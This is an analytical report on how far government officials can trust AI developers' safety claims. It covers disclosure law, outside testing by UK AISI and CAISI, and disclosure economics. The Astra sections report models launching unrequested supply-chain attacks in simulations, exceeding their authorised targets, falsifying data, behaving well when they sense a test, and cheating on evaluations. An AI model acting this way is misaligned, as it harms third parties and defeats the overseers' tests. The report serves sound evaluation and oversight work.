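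A developer may also keep quiet to avoid annoying officials, which is the hardest limit to detect. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI criticised the government's access process in the same paragraph of its June post that said it was complying, and Altman also complained on X. Two weeks later, with the model on general sale, he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He may have changed his mind after watching the testers work. OpenAI's criticism at least shows that a company can object to the process publicly while it still needs officials' goodwill. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would reveal that officials had missed something or had asked for a change it thought foolish.

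### The confidentiality terms for Mythos partners

For about the first five weeks, Glasswing partners' agreements with Anthropic largely prevented them from giving officials and the public a second opinion on Mythos Preview. The policy at the time required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had publicly named its launch partners in April, and its announcement included comments from some organisations that had used the model, but other partners could not freely say that they were taking part.

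Anthropic began to relax the terms in the week of 11 May. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported for Reuters that partners could now generally disclose their involvement. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. They still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, so the embargo on unpatched flaws remained in place.

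Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, had objected to the old terms in a letter to Amodei. He wrote that a hospital or a large utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller organisations that run similar software. He accepted that the recipients would need vetting. He also asked OpenAI to let members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme share serious findings, including with Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

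Most accounts of this episode rely on The Wall Street Journal or Reuters. The Journal reported the change on 17 or 18 May (later articles disagree about the day), and Reuters carried a statement from Anthropic on the 18th. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, Digital Today and Tech Brew all relay the Journal, while American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* relays Reuters. Much of what these five or six articles contain comes from a single Anthropic spokesperson, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent reports would be.

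The accounts disagree on whether there was a nondisclosure agreement. Gottheimer's letter and the Journal say that partners signed one. Anthropic told Reuters that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that the agreements partners signed contained confidentiality protections. Both can be true, since a clause in a larger contract can bind a partner as tightly as a separate document. American Banker, citing Reuters, left out this distinction when it wrote that Anthropic was dropping a nondisclosure agreement.

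The other is what prompted the change. A press release from the congressman's office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), presents the change as a response to his letter. Quartz says he sent the letter on Monday 18 May, but Reuters and Gizmodo say Anthropic had started telling partners about the change the week before. If those dates are right, the letter cannot have caused it, though he may have raised the matter privately beforehand. Officials, too, have reasons to overstate their influence. Competition may also have played a part, since OpenAI had just announced Daybreak, a similar but more open programme.

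Anthropic says partners asked for the confidentiality terms because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. This is plausible, since a bank wouldn't want criminals to learn that it had just found 50 vulnerabilities in its systems. But to protect their findings, partners need only a promise that Anthropic and the other partners will keep them secret. The old terms also stopped partners from talking about their own work, which was unnecessary unless they also wanted an excuse to refuse questions.

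The relaxation quickly produced outside evidence. On 18 May the chief security officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published what his firm had learned from the model. By Gizmodo's summary, he thought Mythos Preview resembled other bug-finding models, except that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. His account is more specific than most of what Anthropic said at launch and easier for another security team to check. A developer that expects officials to trust its own account would do well to let early users speak freely to those officials from the start.

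### What California requires developers to publish

Despite these limits on speech, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers to say some things publicly. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

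A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests models against them, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't define "material", so it may be unclear whether this rule covers a change like Anthropic's May rewording of its CB-2 threshold, which the company called a clarification.

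Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, or earlier. The basic report is modest, covering matters such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
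- the other steps they took under their framework

All of this can go in a system card. The act does not define "third-party evaluators", so it's unclear whether a government institute counts as one. Even if it does, the developer has to report only the extent of the institute's involvement, not its conclusions.

A developer must file the report when it gives a partner a model to use, but not when it gives officials one to test, because the act excludes access that is primarily for developing or evaluating a model. Use and evaluation can be hard to separate. In Glasswing, many partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement. Anthropic owed no report yet if they were mainly evaluating the model, but the report was arguably due when they received it if they were mainly using it to secure their own software.

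The act also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue, only large developers face fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a public finding that it had misled people could do more damage than the fine.

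This law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human criminal plan and run a cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage results. That danger worried officials most about Mythos and Fable, but a misleading statement about it might not break this law.

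Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe the nature of the redaction and, as far as the reason for it allows, explain that reason. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A useful note might say that the developer cut two pages on how the model got past DNA suppliers' checks because they would help someone repeat it, which explains much more than "removed for security". These duties apply only to redactions, however, and the act asks for summaries, so a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without readers seeing any gap. The only protection then is the ban on misleading statements, and the act doesn't require an outside audit to check compliance with it.

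The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A nondisclosure term in an access agreement under Order 14409 might therefore excuse a company from a disclosure that California would otherwise require. The August 2024 testing agreements may not count as contracts, because they are memoranda with no legal force.

Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Under SB 53, a developer cannot use a contract to stop employees who handle the risk of such incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious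 danger or a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can also report misleading statements about a framework. These protections do not cover talking to journalists.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the act as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now, the companies' practices and disclosures are further along than the government's checks. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

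### Reading claims about government involvement

The easiest way to read a launch post is to assume every word is true and ask what else could also be true. The sentences below all come from 2026, and the last two are paraphrased.

| Claim | What it establishes, if true | What it does not establish | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ongoing discussions with US government officials" (Anthropic, 7 April) | Officials had heard about Mythos Preview more than once | Which officials, how early, or whether they used the model | Did the talks start before the company decided how to release it? |
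| "we previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" (OpenAI, 26 June) | Officials heard OpenAI's account before the launch | That they tested the model or agreed with the account | Which results did the preview leave out? |
| "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" (OpenAI, 3 September) | People outside OpenAI tried to break Astra's safeguards | Who they were, who paid them, or whether any were officials | How long did they have, and which attacks still work? |
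| The government supported a wider release of GPT-5.6, barring concerns in further testing (OpenAI, 26 June) | Somebody in government had reacted favourably | That testing was complete or the support final | Who said so, and did they repeat it after the tests? |
| CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and thought them extremely strong (Anthropic, after the June shutdown) | Government testers examined the filters | That they thought the model safe or approved its return | Will CAISI confirm this in its own words? |

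Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) attributes the claim of support to OpenAI. The condition at the end of the claim matters a great deal because the further tests were the main reason to wait. Shortening the claim to "the government supports the launch" would present a provisional reaction as a final judgment.

A public statement can mislead by the way it links two events. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing "following several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Five weeks earlier the White House had opposed giving the model to about 70 more organisations, but a reader of that sentence would probably conclude that the government had helped to plan the expansion and was content with it. "Following" means only that the collaboration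 came first, and "close collaboration" could fairly describe a month in which officials argued against the plan and then gave up. The sentence doesn't establish whether the government agreed to the final list, which mattered because a quarrel over who was on the partner list came shortly before the order against Fable 5.

OpenAI used the phrase "has been shared" to describe telling the government about its preview partners. "Shared" is a weak verb because it would be accurate whether officials never read a list of partners or cut it in half. The phrase also omits when this happened and whether anyone replied. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders could not ask them.

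Claims about what would have happened are even harder to check. After three safety incidents involving its models, Anthropic assured Congress that the safeguards on its commercial products "would have prevented" the behaviour. Representative Greg Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs, and complained that it had shared very little about its follow-up experiments (Casar, 2026). His objection identifies the evidence that would settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the assurance was wrong.

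### Why testing sounds like approval

If a developer's launch post says that the government tested its model, readers will assume the model passed. Car buyers would assume the same if a carmaker advertised that the government had crash-tested its new model, since it would be odd for a company to bring up a test its product had failed. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, a conclusion that listeners draw from someone's choice to mention something, although the words don't state it.

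Because officials tested the model before the company released it, the impression that they approved it is stronger. That inference would be sound for a new medicine, but US officials have no general power to block an AI model's release.

A developer can truthfully say that CAISI tested its model before release whether the testers had a month and found nothing, found a serious flaw that the developer fixed, found one that it left in place, or ran out of time halfway through. The testers are unlikely to correct a false impression, particularly now that the centre has stopped publishing, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from doing so.

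The sentence counts slightly in the developer's favour, because it shows a willingness to let outsiders test the model and risk an embarrassing discovery. But five leading developers have testing agreements with the centre, so this does little to distinguish one from another.

Occasionally a company can truthfully say that the government permitted a release. On 26 June, Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The word "allowed" was accurate because the commerce secretary's letter two weeks earlier had required government approval. But officials had decided who could have the model under export rules, and had not certified that it was safe.

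California bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so the ban might cover an accurate claim that leaves a false impression. The attorney general would have to show that the impression was material and concerned catastrophic risk or its management. The company could answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. A vague mention of testing would probably not violate the ban.

A developer can avoid the problem by stating what the testers did and didn't decide. It might write that CAISI had a near-final version for nine days, tested its hacking ability with the safeguards off, and reported two weaknesses, one of which the company fixed. It could add that CAISI did not test for biological risks and neither approved nor opposed the release. Some of those details may be confidential, so the developer should secure the right to publish them before signing the access agreement. If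 officials refuse, it can still ask for permission to say that an agreement limits what it may disclose.

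## Checking the developer's account against outside tests

An outsider can check a developer's claims most easily when someone else tests the same model and publishes the results. UK AISI has done this for Mythos Preview and Astra. Its results largely support what Anthropic and OpenAI said about the models' hacking ability, but complicate OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. CAISI has published much less about American models, and it stopped releasing its assessments in June 2026.

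### Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software and could exploit some without human help. UK AISI published its own results about a week after the April launch. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

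The other is the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck on the site's ordinary computers, so UK AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

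These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance over earlier models. They don't test its claims about flaws in real software, because UK AISI had planted an attack route in these ranges. The ranges also lacked active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

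Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the post backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. Tom Quinn of the news site Digit thought it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described. Quinn is right that the tests left that question open, but they set a lower bound on the model's ability, because it was still making progress when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

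Later tests favoured Anthropic. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. So if an official heard in March that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models, that was probably true, but only for a few weeks.

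### Astra's hacking ability

Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, which left some doubt about OpenAI's Critical label for Astra. However, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

On 1 December UK AISI published a result that supports OpenAI's label more strongly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median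 successful run cost $429 for Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's many caveats about the test. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start. UK AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The models' own safeguards were also off. Some of Irregular's targets may therefore have been better protected than Zero Energy, so the two results need not conflict. The test came three months after Astra's release, too late to help anyone judging OpenAI's label in September.

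### Astra's behaviour

OpenAI also claimed that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was more likely to do what its users intended and stay within the limits they set. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the best-aligned model in the world. OpenAI cited its own tests comparing the two models. In one, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had both models continue them in a simulation, and used an AI monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol.

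UK AISI tested Astra in a more tempting situation. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, on a simulated system where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. UK AISI then watched for whether Astra would, without being asked, attempt a supply chain attack by tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system.

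OpenAI included early results from this test in its system card on 3 September. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, in which Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

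| Test | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 0% | 48% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 | 73 |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| Completing an unrequested supply chain attack in simulation | UK AISI | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |

The two sets of UK AISI figures for Astra differ by more than chance would explain. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so it may have changed the scenarios, but the published accounts don't show whether it did. It matters more that the card gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on UK AISI's test, so its readers could not tell that Astra had done worse than the older model. UK AISI may not have had that figure yet. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain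 Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI left the outside findings out of its launch announcement. Her employer, Socket, sells protection against such attacks, but anyone can check her claim against the announcement.

The results can all be accurate. An ordinary coding task rarely gives a model a reason to leave its assigned work, whereas UK AISI's exercise gave it a strong one. A weaker model could also be just as willing to attack but lack the skill to succeed. OpenAI's 0% figure is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's test, since both concern whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. Perhaps Astra's training had prepared it better for OpenAI's version of the problem. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to explain how its tests related to the training, and added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

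Even UK AISI's findings were mixed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. UK AISI saw no sabotage in a separate test of whether Astra would undermine AI safety research.

Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised one, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about its conduct in the real world. But UK AISI did not dismiss the result, because models from another developer had wrongly called parts of real environments simulated before going out of bounds. The same problem affects favourable findings. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw Astra falsify data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits OpenAI's claim. But Astra showed awareness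 of being tested in over 40% of samples, and Apollo had only three days. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

An official who hears "better aligned" in a briefing should ask in which situations that is true, and whether any outside tester has found one where the older model did better. For everyday office use, OpenAI's coding simulation is probably the better guide. UK AISI's test is more relevant to the rare incidents that worry governments, several of which began much like the test scenario.

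### CAISI's results on American models

The American centre has published much less about American models. In late 2024, under its original name, it worked with the British institute to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The British institute lists both tests among its publications.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best public example of CAISI finding something a developer had missed. It reports that CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that does tasks on a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and got an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product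 but attacked it in earnest after release, so early access alone did not protect the first customers. OpenAI presented this as an example of successful cooperation, and a company has less reason to write about a finding it disputed or ignored.

CAISI also published figures on American models when it used four of them as a baseline for evaluating three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An official can use these figures to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of the time with a weak rival, but not to judge whether 8% was safe enough.

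The public has almost nothing from CAISI itself about the models at issue in the summer of 2026. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the government forced the model offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards don't show whether CAISI found nothing or reported findings that the developers could not or did not want to publish.

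### How independent CAISSI is

CAISI earns nothing from the sale of a model, so it lacks the developer's main conflict of interest. But it has little money and depends on officials with interests of their own. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer had estimated in July that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. By either estimate, the US has the leading developers but spends far less than the UK on testing their models.

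The centre also keeps losing its directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It was reasonable to worry about him judging his former employer and its rivals, but barring him from decisions about those companies would have addressed that. Dismissing him over a quarrel with one company would itself be a reason to doubt the centre's neutrality. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre.

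CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June, the week after President Trump signed Order 14409. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop while the administration carried out the order, according to people who spoke to the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued its tests and shared the results inside the government. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The framework under the order was ready in August, so the reported reason for the halt should no longer have applied. Members of Congress began asking about the halt that month, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

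At least one joint result appeared after June. In July, UK AISI published an assessment, conducted with CAISI, that found the open Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. A single publication favorable to American developers is weak evidence that CAISI can still speak freely. An unfavorable result about an American model would be better evidence.

Political pressure on such reports predates this order. In October 2024 NIST helped run an exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including one of Meta's models. NIST never published the resulting report. People familiar with it said officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said releasing similar work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, according to The Decoder's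 *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

In November, two former officials anonymously revealed to the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute or change findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second argument deserves weight, because being ignored has been one of CAISSI's biggest problems and its results can do more good if they reach the president's advisers. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision to shut down Fable 5.

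But influence doesn't require an informal reporting line. The White House could ask for every assessment as soon as it is ready and still let the centre publish a version without the dangerous details. As long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside can check whether a finding changed before it reached the White House.

OpenAI has lobbied to protect the centre's role and asked for more funding for it. That may reflect respect for its staff, who, according to Transformer, include some of the strongest technical people in Washington. A developer might also rather be tested by a small civilian body with no power over releases than by the security agencies, which could delay a launch.

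### UK AISI's dependence on access

UK AISI has more money, publishes its findings and has no American company to protect. But no law entitles it to access a model, so it depends on voluntary arrangements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Any of them can decline, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

The US government can also delay outside testing. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

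If so, the policy had not kept UK AISI from seeing models early. The institute had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the June release and tested Astra before its public release in September. The request, as reported, was about who tests first. But when a company releases a model soon after American testers finish, testing second can mean testing after the public release.

The December result shows that OpenAI continued to cooperate with UK AISI, because the institute had by then tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, and only OpenAI could have supplied that version. The result doesn't establish whether UK AISI had the model before release or had to wait for the Americans, and it isn't evidence about Anthropic. UK AISI's 23 October post on Mythos 5 isn't evidence of new access either, because it concerned an incident in July.

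A tester that relies on the developer's goodwill might soften its criticism to keep it. There is some evidence against this in OpenAI's case, because UK AISI published an embarrassing finding about Astra in September and still had access to a newer OpenAI model by December. One case can't rule out subtler effects, such as a tester choosing a gentler test or agreeing to publish later.

Independence also doesn't prevent mistakes. UK AISI made the set-up error in Zero Energy, and a worse one in July, when agents in its hacking tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. That exercise compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. UK AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it later named this as a possible cause, according to OpenAI. When UK AISI investigated the incident, it had a stake in how the blame was divided between the models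 and its own instructions, much as a developer does when it investigates its own product. But it published the facts that count against it. It also reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, the problem that made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain.

### The US government's competing roles

Moving the tests from a company to the US government replaces one conflict of interest with several. The government tests AI models, buys them, restricts their sale, promotes the companies that make them and fights one of those companies in court. Different offices do these things, but they answer to the same president, and sometimes to the same cabinet secretary.

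| Role | Example | How it could bend a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | The commerce secretary is responsible for both CAISSI and the success of American AI abroad | Leniency towards American models, severity towards Chinese ones |
| Customer | The NSA and other agencies use Mythos | Leniency towards a model they want, and secrecy about abilities they hope to use |
| Restrictor | The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline | Reluctance to publish tests showing that the danger was small |
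| Litigant | The Pentagon is defending its supply-chain label against Anthropic | Severity towards Anthropic, or silence about results that might help its case |

The centre's own mandate includes promotion. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He later presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The measurements may well be right, and NIST published enough detail for others to question them. But Lutnick could use them to promote American models, and he might not have been able to do that with a test that compared those models with a fixed safety standard. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two newer Chinese models matched the hacking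 ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, and emphasised that the gap had narrowed.

The Fable 5 shutdown was most awkward for the Commerce Department. Its secretary signed the order, but according to Anthropic, its testing centre, CAISI, was impressed by the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. Publishing that opinion would have undermined the department. There is no public evidence that anyone suppressed such a report, but CAISI could not have released one in the normal way because the June publishing halt came just before the dispute.

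These pressures push in different directions, but they don't cancel out, because they apply unequally across developers and models. The government is in court against Anthropic but not OpenAI, and it wants to use some models more than others. Even if the opposing pressures were equally strong on average, the government would not be neutral.

### What agreement between a developer and a tester shows

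When an outside tester reaches the same conclusion as the developer, the developer probably didn't invent its results. The agreement is stronger evidence if the tester could have found and reported something different. UK AISI wrote and scored its own tests for Mythos Preview and published the failures along with the successes, so its agreement with Anthropic about a large advance is good evidence. Its tests did not cover the thousands of flaws in real software, so they don't support Anthropic's claim about those.

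The weight of agreement between a developer and an outside tester also depends on what they agree about. Both can benefit from a finding that a new model is remarkably powerful, because the developer wants customers and the tester may want funding. Agreement that the safeguards work is stronger evidence if the tester would have gained attention by breaking them. A tester that has only a few days with a version the developer chose may also repeat the developer's mistakes. For example, if the model notices that it is being tested and behaves well, both will report good behaviour.

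The publishing halt weakens the evidence. Suppose developers call 100 models safe, but 25 of them have a serious flaw. An outside tester finds the flaw in 15 of the 25 and misses it in the other 10. If the tester publishes everything, 85 models get a clean report and 10 of those (12%) are flawed, which is about half the original rate of 25%. If officials let it publish only 5 of the 15 flaws it found, 95 models have no reported flaw and 20 of those (21%) are flawed. If it publishes nothing, the public learns nothing from the testing and the rate is still 25%.

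Officials who see the unpublished results can learn about all 15 flaws. They can also question the testers without the developer present, and ask what the testers had no time to examine.

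## How far a company's assessment of its own product can be trusted

Outside tests of a new model are often late, partial or secret, so officials have to decide how much weight to give the developer's own account. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In their models, how far a buyer should trust a seller depends largely on whether the buyer can check the seller's claims.

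### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but can't lie, because buyers will open the box later. If he says "there are at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Grossman assumed the seller would never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news, and found that the seller still couldn't profit from hiding it.

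The same reasoning can apply to test results. Suppose that a standard test scores models from 1 (safest) to 4 (most dangerous), that equal numbers of models get each score, and that everyone knows every developer has run it. Officials who heard nothing about a model might guess the average, 2.5. Developers with a 1 or a 2 would publish their scores to avoid that guess. Only developers with a 3 or a 4 would then stay silent, so officials would guess 3.5, and developers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave only developers with a 4 staying silent, so officials would know that any unpublished score was a 4.

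Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and said his model could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In the model, the buyer responds to any missing information with "extreme skepticism" and assumes it is very unfavourable. The buyer treats vague statements the same way. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

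### Why a developer can still keep quiet

Milgrom pointed out that his result needs a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Officials at a briefing usually can't verify it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains managers' reluctance to share news by dropping Milgrom's assumption. In Dye's model, shareholders don't know whether the manager has any news to share.

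Suppose that only 12 of 24 developers ran the test, with three getting each score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and that officials can't tell who ran it. The 12 that didn't run it are silent because they have nothing to report, and their models average 2.5. If the six developers with a 3 or a 4 also stay silent, the 18 silent models average 2.83. A developer with a 3 or a 4 therefore looks better by saying nothing, while one with a 2 still gains by publishing. As a result, officials see the good scores and treat the worst models as only slightly worse than average.

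Officials could restore the pressure to disclose by finding out which tests the developer has run, before they see any results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. This is a good reason to ask for a full list of tests in an AI briefing. But a developer that must list every test may avoid running one it expects to go badly. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will test too little when testing is expensive, and the prospect of an embarrassing result can also discourage testing.

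Officials also have limited time. In a version of Milgrom's 1981 model, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of information, and the seller picks the most favourable ones. The buyer's best response is to assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If a developer has 20 results and presents five in an hour, officials should assume that the other 15 are no better than the weakest of the five. That may be unfair to a developer that chose the five for relevance, but the developer can correct the impression by handing over the rest.

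A developer's silence is also hard to interpret when the developer may not be free to speak. Classification, nondisclosure terms and embargoes on unpatched flaws are all innocent reasons for leaving information out, and a developer with something to hide can use them as an excuse. Officials who know the terms of the restrictions can judge which omissions they explain, but the public often can't.

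Every buyer in Grossman's example wants more apples, but a result showing great hacking skill is good news for a customer and bad news for a regulator. An official therefore can't assume that a missing result is unfavourable without knowing which audience the developer most wants to please.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check with little effort, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. OpenAI's description of Astra as the best-aligned model in the world is closer to the doctor's claim. The pressure to disclose doesn't apply to such statements, because sellers of bad products can make them just as easily as sellers of good ones.

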